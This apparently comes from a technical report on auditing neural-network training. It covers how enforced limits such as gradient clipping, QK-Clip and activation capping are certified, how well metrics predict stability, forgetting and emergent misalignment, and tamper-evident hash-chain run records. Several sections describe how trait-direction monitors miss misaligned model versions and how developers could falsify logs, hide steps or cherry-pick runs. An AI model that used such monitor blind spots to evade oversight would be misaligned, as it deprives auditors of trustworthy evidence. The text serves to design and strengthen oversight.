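Gradient clipping is the most familiar enforced limit. Suppose the gradient is (24, 32), which has a norm of 40, and the ceiling is 1.0. The code divides both entries by 40 and applies (0.6, 0.8), which has a norm of exactly 1. The developer can truthfully certify that "the applied norm never exceeded 1.0". This would also be true if the raw norm had been 4 million, so it can't be used to judge whether training went smoothly. The developer therefore has to specify in the certificate whether the bound applies to the raw norm or the applied norm.

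Fields's claim that clipping alone is "not attestable" seems wrong, or at least badly put. An enforced limit is among the easiest to verify, because the verifier needs to establish only that the enforcing code ran at every step with the agreed ceiling. A zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing the gradients. But the verified fact is of little use. Under the simplest update rule, a ceiling of 1.0 does mean that no single batch can move the weights by more than the learning rate, but other optimizers weaken even this guarantee. Newhouse and colleagues note that AdamW, a standard optimizer, does not control the size of its updates in the way that Muon, a newer one, does. The verifier also can't assume that the code ran as intended. A certificate based on the intended settings of Marin's filter on weight updates would have been false for the steps when the filter was accidentally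 off.

#### Attention scores in Kimi K2

Attention layers compare tokens by multiplying a "query" vector for one token by a "key" vector for another. The product, suitably scaled, is an attention score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, a report on a language model with a trillion weights, found that these scores passed 1,000 in a medium-sized test run, a level that usually makes training unstable. Their remedy, QK-Clip, works on each attention head separately:

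1. During the forward pass, record the head's largest score, S.
2. Update the weights as usual.
3. If S is above the threshold τ, set γ = τ/S and multiply the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each.

With τ = 100 and S = 400, γ is a quarter, so both sets of weights shrink by half and their product falls to a quarter. (Kimi K2's heads share part of their keys. The code leaves that part alone and shrinks the matching query weights by the full γ.)

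The correction comes after the forward and backward passes, so a training step that produces a score of 400 still uses the 400. The code acts only after a score has exceeded 100, although the report describes the scores as capped at 100. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads triggered the correction at least once, so each of those heads exceeded the limit. A certificate for Kimi K2 therefore can't truthfully state that no attention score exceeded 100 at any step. It can state that whenever a head's score exceeded 100, the code shrank that head's weights before the next step.

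After step 70,000 no head triggered the clip, so the raw scores were staying below 100 without it. An auditor would learn more from a log of how often a limiter acted than from a log of the limited values.

A soft cap replaces each score s with c · tanh(s/c), which can never exceed c. With c = 30, a raw score of 90 becomes 29.9 and a raw score of 900 becomes 30.0. The limit holds within the same step, but the raw scores can keep growing, which is why *Kimi K2* rejects the method. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) tried both remedies with a bound of 30 in four training runs whose attention was collapsing, and both restored all four. The two remedies worked about equally well, but only the soft cap supports the claim that no score above 30 ever entered the softmax.

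#### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues turned their calibrated range into an enforced one. If h is the activation, v the assistant direction (with length 1) and τ the limit, the program replaces h by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. Take τ = 5. A projection of 2 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the program adds 3v and the projection becomes 5. A projection of 7 gives 0, and nothing changes. Despite the name, then, this "cap" is a floor. In Qwen3-32B the program applies it at every token in layers 46 to 53 of 64. Unlike QK-Clip, it changes the computation under way, so the limit holds for the answer that the user gets.

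With the floor in place, harmful responses to prompts that push the model into a bad persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on the paper's tests of ability. Roughly 40% of the harmful responses remained, even though the metric stayed within its limit at every token in those layers.

#### Floors for learned updates

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, published in September 2026, combine a theorem with enforcement. Their setting is a deployed graph neural network, which classifies items partly by what they are linked to. A learned update proposes changes to the network's internal state while it answers. A separate checker then bounds the worst damage that the changes could do. If the bound is within budget, the user gets the new answer, and otherwise the old network's answer. For every item and every class, this guarantees that

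new probability ≥ e^(−H) · old probability,

where H is the budget per item. With H = 0.1, a class that had a probability of 0.80 keeps at least 0.72. It follows that the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones is at most H nats, so this is an enforced limit on output drift. The guarantee holds however bad the proposed update is, and the whole procedure takes 1.42 times as long as running the old network. But the floor is relative to the old network, and it protects the old network's mistakes along with everything else.

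### Every step, most steps or on average

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez carefully specify what each of their three guarantees covers. The floor limits the damage to every item. A second budget limits the weighted average damage across all the items in one call. An average budget of 0.01 over 100 equally weighted items would allow one item to suffer damage of 1.0 if the other 99 suffered none, so the limit per item is also needed. The third guarantee is statistical and states with 95% confidence that at most 0.95% of calls do worse than the old network by more than a small tolerance. It applies only to calls drawn in the same way as the audited ones.

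Claims about gradient norms need the same care. The claim that 99% of OPEN-1B's steps after warm-up stayed below 0.383 doesn't cover the other 800 or so steps, which include a spike of 6.88. An average is even less useful for detecting spikes, because one spike barely changes it.

The weaker claims take much less computation to check, though. Suppose an auditor recomputes 300 steps chosen at random and finds all of them within the limit. If more than 1% of the steps had broken it, the chance of a clean sample would have been below 5%. The same 300 steps are enough whether the run has ten thousand steps or ten million. But a sample of that size can't show that every step stayed within the limit. It can give a good estimate of the average clipped norm, since no unseen step can be above the ceiling, but one enormous unseen value could ruin an estimate of the average raw norm.

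Some quantities never decrease, such as the number of times clipping has been applied. If such a total is under its limit at the end of the run, it was under the limit throughout, so the auditor needs only the final value. Gradient norms, entropy and weight distance can rise and fall, so their final values don't show whether they stayed within bounds earlier in the run.

A developer can sometimes turn a claim about every step into a claim about a single final value. The largest gradient norm so far never decreases, so if the code updated it at every step, its final value shows whether the norm ever exceeded the bound. A similar method works for the weights' distance from their starting point. The sum of the distances they move in each step is never less than that distance, so if the weights moved 0.8 in total, they were never more than 0.8 from where they began.

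### Where the thresholds come from

Fields says that the limit of 10 on the gradient spike ratio is empirical and calls a breach "a well-established anomaly signal", but presents no supporting data. To justify the limit, one would collect runs that went wrong and runs that did not, and look for the ratio that best separates them. The ratio went far above 10 in both OPEN-1B and Manacá-1B without lasting harm, and 10 seems to have been chosen because it is a round number.

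The other range that Fields proposes is worse. It requires the monitored eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian to lie between 0.8 and 1.2, again without a derivation. For the ordinary Laplacian of a graph with unweighted connections, the smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and the largest is at least 2 if the graph has any connections. So every such graph fails if the monitoring includes either end. With a normalised Laplacian, all the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so a graph can pass. If 100 points are all connected to one another, every eigenvalue except the zero is about 1.01, and the largest 20 pass. If the same points form a ring, the largest eigenvalue is 2, and the model fails. The result therefore depends on how the graph is built, which Fields does not specify.

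Lu and colleagues tested thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and kept the 25th, which gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving ability. The average ordinary response also lies roughly at the 25th percentile. That threshold makes sense for an intervention, but an alarm set there would go off constantly.

A small trial run can also mislead. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 trial flights to predict how often their scripted pilot would succeed. For scenes with several obstacles they predicted 40%, and the full campaign gave 44.6%. They report a miss of 10.6 standard deviations and attribute it to the uneven difficulty of hard scenes. But that figure reflects only the random error of the full campaign. If about a quarter of the trial flights had several obstacles, as in the campaign, the prediction had a standard error of about 3 percentage points,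 so a miss of 4.6 points is unremarkable. The software flagged the deviation without halting the campaign because the declared criterion was a broad band, whereas a tight limit around the prediction would have stopped a good campaign.

The best-founded threshold in this group is the tolerance of Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, who based it on observed drops in accuracy. In development calls where accuracy had dropped by 0.1 percentage points, the median change in loss was 0.0021 nats, so they set the tolerance at 0.002. They add that this does not convert loss into accuracy, and they audit accuracy separately. Where rounding is the only concern, the threshold can be derived mathematically. *TTrace* (2025), a tool that finds bugs by comparing a training program with a trusted reference, bases its allowed discrepancy on a formal analysis of how large rounding errors can get.

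## Whether a metric within bounds shows a sound model

Even if an auditor confirms that a metric stayed within its limit for the whole run, the model may not be sound. Judging soundness by the metric can produce a miss, where a bad model's metric stays within bounds, or a false alarm, where a good model's metric goes outside them. How often each error happens depends on what "sound" means. A network can train without numerical trouble and still lose abilities it had before, or keep every ability and give dangerous advice. The statistics developers log most often, such as gradient norms, carry some information about numerical trouble but very little about dangerous behaviour.

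### Numerical stability

Gradient spikes are associated with problems in training. *SPAM* (2025), which proposes a modified optimizer, examined the first 1,000 steps of language-model training and found that gradient spikes coincided with bumps in the loss. The spikes appeared across different layers, architectures and model sizes. In *CAST*'s comparison of training methods, the method with the fewest spikes (one in 4,500 steps) also had the lowest average loss on fresh text. However, *CAST* proposed that method itself, and one result doesn't show that having fewer spikes caused the lower loss.

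*K2-Horizon* models the chance that a loss spike begins at a given step, adjusting for the time since the last spike and the last restart. Each standard deviation by which the gradient norm was raised (on a log scale) over the preceding ten steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and by 1.8 in the second. The norm therefore helps predict spikes, but spikes are rare. Counting the discarded branches, the first phase had 267 spike episodes in at least 210,000 steps, or about one per 800 steps. A rise of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by 3.6, but only to roughly 1 in 220. The raw norm also exceeded the clipping ceiling of 1.0 on about 1.5% of steps, or more than 3,000 times, so most breaches of a limit set there would have been false alarms.

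Many loss spikes do no lasting damage. *ZClip* (2025) reports a distinction between benign spikes, from which training recovers, and malignant ones, which end in divergence. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on a language model with 300 billion weights, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and barely affect the model, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to random guessing. *K2-Horizon* reports both kinds. In one case the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. In another it rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The developers restarted training from about 2,100 steps earlier and passed the same point without trouble. A limit on the largest gradient norm does not measure how long a spike lasts, which seems to matter more than how high it peaks.

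Nobody has settled what causes the spikes in large runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches where spikes occurred contained many long, repeated sequences of text, and that ignoring those sequences removed many of the spikes. But the same sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data and not in another. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists three candidate mechanisms and treats the question as open. It also gives a two-weight example in which the spike is part of reaching a stable solution. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, which is zero whenever the product of the weights is 1, but the loss surface is far steeper around (5, 0.2) than around (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.95, a run that starts on a steep part overshoots, its loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights settle where the surface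 is flatter.

Gradient norms can also stay within bounds while training becomes unstable. Adam, a standard optimizer, divides each gradient by the root of a running average of its square. While gradients are tiny, that average decays, by 0.1% per step at a common setting. After 1,000 steps it is down to 37% of its old value, and a gradient of a given size then moves the weights 1.65 times as far. Eventually an update overshoots and the loss spikes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces this mechanism in several networks. In a language model with 187 million weights, the gradient norms of certain layers shrank before a spike, so checking them against an upper limit would not have revealed the problem, though a measure of curvature did mark the spike's onset.

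A slow rise in the gradient norm is just as hard to interpret. In *K2-V2*'s completed run, the norm drifted upward for half of training and never returned to its starting level, and the developers say this needs more investigation. An auditor with the finished weights can also measure the loss on fresh text, which is a better test of whether training worked than any gradient log.

### Retained capability

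The best-supported link between a metric and a model's soundness is between output drift and forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks, using both reinforcement learning and worked examples, and measured how much performance they lost on unrelated benchmarks. A curve fitted to the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image network and 71% in language models. The size of the weight change did not track forgetting consistently. For the toy network, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would require the least output drift and trained on those. The network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

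*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship between output drift and lost performance. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about a quarter of the variation in lost performance. Some models drifted more than others but forgot less. The paper estimated drift from 100 examples, and noise in those estimates may partly explain why the correlation wasn't stronger. Staying within a limit on output drift is decent evidence that a fine-tuned model has kept its abilities, but the limit needs to be calibrated for each kind of model and task.

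Policy entropy has a more mixed record, though extreme values are hard to misread. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model being trained to edit code that succeeded so rarely that it got almost no useful feedback. Its policy entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and its answers shrank to about four tokens. A lower bound on entropy would have revealed the failure, and so would reading a few of the answers.

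Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, studied less extreme cases by training a 7-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. Without intervention, the model's entropy collapsed, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) rose quickly and then levelled off. Accuracy ended up higher when they kept entropy near its initial level. The model also became overconfident as its entropy collapsed. Training raised the probabilities it gave to both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them, and settings that lowered entropy further made the overconfidence worse.

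The rank correlation between entropy and score ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on a test of following instructions. The +0.63 was for the average score over 64 attempts, and the correlation on the same test fell to −0.32 when one success in 64 was enough. Entropy tends to fall throughout training, so a strong correlation may only mean that the score also moved steadily in one direction. Smaller training sets generally lowered entropy too, yet a model trained on about 600 problems did roughly as well as one trained on 17,000. Jin and colleagues conclude that entropy is not a reliable proxy for performance on most benchmarks.

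CKA, the similarity score for internal representations, can be low when a network's answers have not changed and high when they have. Take a network whose last layer has one neuron and which answers "yes" when that neuron's activation is positive. Four inputs produce activations of −2, −1, 1 and 2. If further training moves the third activation from 1 to 50, every answer stays the same, but the CKA between the old and new networks is 0.18. If training instead reverses the sign of all four activations, every answer changes, but CKA is 1. These cases are extreme, and real layers have thousands of neurons, but these examples rule out any general guarantee from a CKA limit alone.

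An internal change can even be a sign that a model will improve. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) disturbed a healthy image network's training by switching to very small batches. An internal statistic moved well before the loss clearly differed, and the movement predicted a later gain in accuracy.

### A certificate that holds while the task fails

Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested networks that read brain signals and guess which of four movements a person is imagining. The certificate was a Lipschitz bound on how much the output scores can change when the input changes. It held for all nine people and every size of input change that Bindra tried. But when an attacker used the worst input change of size 0.25 it could find, the average accuracy of one network, EEGNet, fell from 59% to 34%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

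The check could not have failed, because a correctly computed bound holds for every input, however badly the network performs. The same bound can also certify that the network's answer won't change, if the gap between the top two scores is large enough. By this stricter test, no example was safe against input changes of any size Bindra tried. So the mathematics did show that the answers were unprotected, but only when it was used to test the answers rather than how far the scores moved.

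Bindra acknowledges that the bound was loose and that a tighter one might certify some examples. The result is therefore weak evidence against certificates in general, but it is a good reason to check that the certified quantity is the one that matters to the user.

### Safe behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition inside the model during this training, with a peak in the gradient norm and a change in the direction the weights were moving. If those signs were reliable, an auditor could look for them in a training log.

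In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for both signs while fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model judge the answers. To find a turn, they compared the direction the fine-tuned weights had moved over the previous five steps with their direction over the next five.

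The model became misaligned, but neither sign reliably accompanied the change. The gradient norm jumped when the training data switched, and once near step 200 for no apparent reason. The weights also turned sharply near step 200 in the first phase, but the turn did not coincide with the harmful answers and did not recur in later phases. Risky data produced higher gradient norms than safe data, but an auditor could use that difference only by knowing what norm to expect from harmless data of the same kind. Rao and colleagues mostly used one model and one dataset, so their results do not rule out the earlier signs, but they do show that a certificate should not rely on them.

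Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, got much further by designing a metric for the purpose:

1. Before fine-tuning, they prompted the model to embody or contradict seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The difference in average activations gave one direction per trait.
2. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction.
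3. A statistical model, fitted to earlier runs whose behaviour they had tested, turned the seven numbers into a predicted share of misaligned answers.

The test covered 468 saved versions of four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. A version counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 versions met this definition. None of the fine-tuning datasets in the test had been used to fit the statistical model. Other metrics were tested as predictors under the same conditions. The last column below applies each metric's error rates to a population in which 5% of versions are dangerous.

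| Metric | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged | Chance that a version which passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 3.1% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The 468 versions come from only 36 training runs, so the rates are uncertain. For training loss, the 95% interval for the share of dangerous versions missed runs from 32% to 66%. Even so, the auditor's estimate changes a great deal after a pass on the seven directions but hardly at all after a pass on training loss or weight drift. The choice of directions matters, since seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous versions and seven directions for unrelated traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9%.

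The size of the drift does not by itself show whether a model is sound. Two runs of the same Llama model moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on two sets of answers to the same questions about extreme sports, one set dangerous and one sensible. The dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the sensible ones at most 0.46%. Yet in two of the four models, the sensible answers moved the activations about two thirds as far as the dangerous ones, or slightly further. A tight limit on total drift would have flagged this harmless training.

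The monitor does not work reliably outside the conditions it was calibrated for. Nghiem and colleagues had calibrated it on runs that trained a small set of added weights. When they applied it to runs that trained all the weights, it missed about 22% of the dangerous versions. On a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that it had not been calibrated for, it missed all of them, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration did not restore reliable detection for these. A drift metric measures the difference between a model and a reference model, so a small drift is reassuring only if the reference was safe.

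On average, the monitor raised its alarm at almost the same time as the behaviour changed. This gives engineers little early warning, but that doesn't matter to an auditor reviewing the run a year later.

### When the metric becomes the target

Most of this evidence comes from runs in which no certificate depended on the metric. When a certificate does depend on it, developers have a reason to control the metric directly, and it can then improve without any improvement in the property it used to indicate.

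Low policy entropy is a warning because it usually means that the model has stopped trying alternatives. Jin and colleagues kept entropy up with an automatic control. Its floor was the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts, measured before training. Whenever entropy fell below the floor, the training formula rewarded higher entropy, and the reward grew until entropy recovered. Accuracy improved in this case, so controlling a metric doesn't have to do harm. But with the control in place, entropy near the floor mainly shows that the control works, and no longer shows that the model would have kept exploring without it.

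Hao and colleagues cite evidence that raising the sampling temperature delays entropy collapse without preventing it. A log of policy entropy would look healthy during the delay.

Improving one metric can worsen a closely related one, as happened with Bindra's brain-signal networks. Bindra trained them to preserve the original signal as well as classify it, and measured preservation by point-by-point error. That error fell for all nine people, but the error in the signal's frequency content rose. Training on the frequency error instead lowered that error but lost the point-by-point gains. In both cases, a certificate that covered only the metric used in training would have shown an improvement.

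*Benchmark Shadows* (2026) argues that internal signals are more reliable than benchmark scores because they are hard to optimize directly. This may be true of the layer-by-layer statistics the paper studies, but not of the metrics most likely to appear in a certificate. Developers already clip gradient norms, reward policy entropy and penalise output drift, and activation capping holds an internal projection above a chosen floor.

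### The detection floor

Some changes to a model would go undetected even if nobody tried to influence the metric. Nagaraj considers a verifier who compares a model's outputs with those of the validated model on a fixed reference set, and who notices a change only if the KL divergence exceeds some threshold δ. Because a model's outputs vary continuously with its weights, any sufficiently small change to the weights will go undetected, however low δ is set above zero. A more sensitive test can shrink the range of undetectable changes but can't eliminate it.

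Nagaraj illustrates the result with the 24-weight classifier from the drift experiments and a threshold of 0.001. The test detected none of the twenty random changes of length 0.01 and all twenty of length 0.05.

The theorem proves that the floor exists but not how large it is. Nagaraj says this and adds that calculating its size would require a separate analysis of each model. The result may also matter less in practice than it seems to, since a change too small to notice on the reference set may be too small to matter anywhere. Changes that barely affect the reference inputs but strongly affect others are a greater concern for an auditor, and the theorem does not estimate how large those effects could be.

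Nagaraj recommends combining continuous monitoring with periodic inspection of the weights, and gives a rule for how often to inspect. If unseen drift can grow by at most 0.02 a month and the verifier can tolerate 0.1, the verifier must inspect the weights at least every five months. But someone has to estimate or assume the monthly rate, and if the true rate is higher, drift could exceed the tolerance between inspections.

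### Combining metrics with behavioural tests

Internal metrics are still useful, especially together, because different failures show up in different metrics and a set can rule out more failures than any single metric can. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) found that single metrics such as gradient norms were informative but incomplete, and that several signals drifted together before training collapsed. The paper established this by looking back from collapses that had already happened, and did not test whether the pattern could forecast a failure during a run.

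Adding metrics also adds false alarms. Suppose a certificate has five limits, as Fields's does, and 5% of sound models breach each one. If the breaches are independent, 23% of sound models will fail at least one limit. An added metric reduces misses only to the extent that it detects unsound models the others miss.

A breach is therefore more useful as a reason to test a model's behaviour than as proof that the model is unsound, and Nghiem and colleagues recommend using their monitor this way. If 50 of 1,000 saved versions were dangerous, the seven-direction monitor, at its error rates, would flag about 68, of which 49 would be dangerous and 19 safe. The auditor could run the expensive behavioural tests on those 68 instead of all 1,000, and would miss about one dangerous version. These numbers hold only for models and training methods like the ones used for calibration, and only for harms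 that the behavioural tests can detect.

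## Records made while the network runs

After training, an auditor can test the finished model and examine its weights, but neither shows how large the gradients were during training. Suppose a network's only weight starts at 0 and trains for two steps with a learning rate of 0.1. If both gradients are −1, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to 0.2. If the gradients are −10 and 8, it moves to 1.0 and then back to 0.2. Both runs end with the same weight, although the largest gradient norm was 1 in one run and 10 in the other. The developer therefore has to record evidence about the gradients during the run, in a form that nobody can change later.

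### What finished weights reveal

Finished weights also don't reliably show what data a network was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, training on two different datasets can reach exactly the same set of models. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the approximate version, in which different batches give nearly identical updates and two contradictory training histories both fit the same model.

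*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer commit, before training, to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. A developer who could choose these afterwards would have far more freedom to construct a false training history that ends at the right weights.

Some traces of the order of training data do survive. Choi and colleagues measure how well a model has memorised a piece of training text by subtracting its loss on that text from its average loss on fresh text. In their experiments on small language models, this difference was largest in the first weights saved after training on the text, and then shrank. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was fine-tuned in six stages, its average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of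 training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses traces of data order to test where a model came from.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses a fine-tuned model's weights to select texts from a large collection. A model trained on those texts performs almost as well as the fine-tuned one. But the texts are a substitute for the original data, and according to the paper, nobody knows how much of the original the weights reveal. An auditor might use such traces in the weights to catch a false account of the training data. None of these methods recovers the gradient norm at a particular step.

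### Building the record

A run record that an outsider can rely on takes shape in four stages:

1. Before the run, the developer commits to the data and their order, the code and settings, the random seed, the starting weights, and the definition and limit of each metric.
2. At every step, the program adds an entry with the step number, a hash of the weights, a hash of the batch, the metric values and the hash of the previous entry.
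3. At short intervals, the developer lodges the latest hash with an outsider, who notes when it arrived.
4. At the end, the developer lodges the number of entries and the hash of the final weights.

Existing proposals cover most of this. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) has the developer publish one hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The hash can also cover declared limits, such as a maximum number of steps, and a ceiling on the gradient norm could be added to these. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) has an entry for each step or saved state, with the step number, the documents in the batch, the model's validation scores and a commitment to the weights. The ledger's final fingerprint includes the number of entries.

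What holds such a record together is a hash chain. Nagaraj defines one as

h₀ = Hash(W₀), hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ)),

where Wₜ stands for the weights at step t, Bₜ for the batch, and ‖ for joining one piece of data to the next. Each hash depends on the one before, so a change at one step alters every later hash. Nagaraj built a chain of ten steps and changed the weights at step 3 by 0.01. All eight hashes from step 3 to step 10 changed. An outsider who holds only h₁₀ can therefore detect an alteration anywhere in the history.

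The outsider's copy is essential because a developer who controlled every copy could change step 3 and recompute the eight hashes. If the developer gives the outsider a hash only at the end, the developer can edit the whole log undetected until then. Giving the outsider a hash every 1,000 steps limits undetected edits to the entries made since the last hash.

Nagaraj's formula leaves out the step number and the metric values. The drift figures travel next to the hash, in a small packet that the developer sends to the verifier. If the verifier kept only the hashes, the developer could later change a drift figure without breaking the chain. It is easy to include both:

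hₜ = Hash(t ‖ Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ) ‖ mₜ),

where mₜ holds the metric values at step t. The chain of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already includes the step number.

Hashing billions of weights at every step can slow training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with this by splitting the data into chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel on the graphics processors and then hashing the joined results. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, instead multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hash the smaller product.

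An example with two weights shows why this works. Suppose the fixed multipliers are 0.6 and 0.8. Then weights of (1, 2) give 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Changing only one weight always changes the result, so keeping it at 2.2 requires changing both, for example to (5, −1). In a large matrix, a change that leaves the compressed version intact has to alter many weights, which makes the change easier to notice when someone recomputes the step.

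Liu and Sharma's full system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a language model with 2 billion weights. It relies on a deliberately scrambled logging program that runs on the developer's machine. They assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption because the developer has full control of the machine.

### Recording only when the model moves

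For models that keep learning in service, Nagaraj considers an entry at every step impractical and proposes event-driven logging. Let Δₜ be the running total of the KL divergences between successive versions of the model, measured on the agreed reference set. After a record at step s, the next one comes at the first step t where

Δₜ − Δₛ > ε,

and the verifier chooses ε. If ε is 0.005 and three steps add 0.002, 0.001 and 0.003, the total reaches 0.006 and the program writes a record at the third step. Nagaraj simulated 500 steps of a 24-weight classifier with this ε. A frozen model produced no records, a slowly learning one produced 29 and a fast one produced 128.

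The running total can miss a large change made in small steps. In the earlier example, where "yes" became much more likely over four steps, the total was only 0.17 bits, so with ε at 0.2 bits the rule would record nothing. Nagaraj also gives a version that measures the divergence from the last recorded model to the current one. This version would trigger a record at the third step, and is the better choice for a limit on drift.

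Neither version is designed for gradient norms, which can spike and recover between two records. To catch these spikes, each record would also have to include the largest norm since the previous one.

Long gaps between records pose a harder problem, because they can mean either that the model has stopped changing or that the developer has withheld records. Nagaraj suggests comparing the gaps with the expected interval, which is roughly ε divided by the average drift per step. The slowly learning classifier produced a record about every 17 steps, so a gap of 300 steps would need an explanation. A simpler precaution is to require an entry at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report. This makes missing entries immediately obvious but doesn't expose false ones.

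### What a valid chain leaves open

If the chain matches the lodged hashes, nobody has altered its entries since the developer lodged those hashes. But the developer may have recorded false values, some steps may have no entry, and the model in use may have come from a different run.

#### False values and the cost of checking them

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* states that its ledger does not verify whether the training computation was correct. To check a recorded gradient norm, an auditor has to recompute it, which requires the weights just before the step and the exact batch. The auditor can't recover the gradient from the recorded norm, because the norm reduces billions of derivatives to one number and different gradients can have the same norm. For example, (0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0) both have a norm of 0.5.

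The difference in storage is large. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one snapshot of a model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes about 810 GB, and that saving a snapshot at each of 100 steps takes 81 TB. The table extends the calculation to 100,000 steps.

| Stored at every step | Size per step | Size for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One metric value | 4 bytes | 400 kB |
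| One 256-bit hash | 32 bytes | 3.2 MB |
| All the weights | 810 GB | 81,000 TB |

A developer can keep every gradient norm and hash in little storage, but is unlikely to keep every set of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the weights from only the most recent 100 steps or so, because they consider 81 TB modest for a cluster that trains such a model. The auditor then has to check each stretch of the run before the developer deletes its weights, and must choose which steps to check only after the developer has fixed the entries for that stretch. A developer who knew the choice in advance could be honest on those steps alone.

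Nguyen and colleagues use a similar method for small networks. After the trainer posts the commitment for a pass through the data, a random draw picks the segments to check, using information that did not exist before the commitment. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every saved state.

Alternatively, the developer could save the weights less often and rebuild the states in between. Saving them every 1,000 steps would again take 81 TB, this time for the whole run of 100,000 steps, but checking a single norm could mean rerunning 999 steps first. Rebuilding also requires the optimizer's state. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, so saving these too would at least triple the storage needed. The developer must also record the random seeds, the numerical precision and the order in which the processors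 add their results.

#### Missing steps

A gap in the step numbers shows that someone has removed an entry from the log, but a developer who never wrote the entry can number the others consecutively. Liu and Sharma make this harder by recording a fingerprint of the weights and the optimizer state before and after each update. The "after" fingerprint of one entry has to match the "before" fingerprint of the next. To hide a step, the developer would have to write an entry that attributes the changes from two batches to one, and anyone who recomputed that entry would find the error.

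Each restart should have its own entry in the chain, naming the state the run returned to. A discarded branch like those of *K2-Horizon* then stays in the chain, so the auditor can see its spikes and decide whether the claim covers them.

The parties also have to agree in advance on what happens when the developer can't produce what the auditor requests. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count a missing or late answer as a failed check and don't let the auditor pick another step instead. Otherwise, a developer could claim to have lost the weights for every step that broke the limit and wait for the auditor to choose one that didn't. An honest developer whose disk breaks would also fail the check, but developers can keep backups to guard against this.

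All this evidence still comes from the developer, who might invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an independent record. A large model trains on many machines, which exchange data over a network at every step. The auditor would install a device on the cables between them to hash the traffic and count the exchanges. If the device counts exchanges for 100,000 steps but the chain has 99,990 entries, ten steps are missing. The auditor could also use the hashes to check a recomputed step, which should reproduce the same messages, including activations and gradients.

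Comparing the contents is harder than checking the count, because the auditor has to know which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model, and the standard communication software has no stable public format for this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with building an openly designed device fast enough for the traffic. The device also can't capture data that moves between processors inside one machine, so it would completely miss a small run on a single machine.

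#### Other runs

Suppose a training set-up breaks its gradient limit in 80% of runs. A developer who tries it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one run that stays within the limit, and can then show the auditor only that one. The record is genuine, but the certificate makes the method look much more stable than it is.

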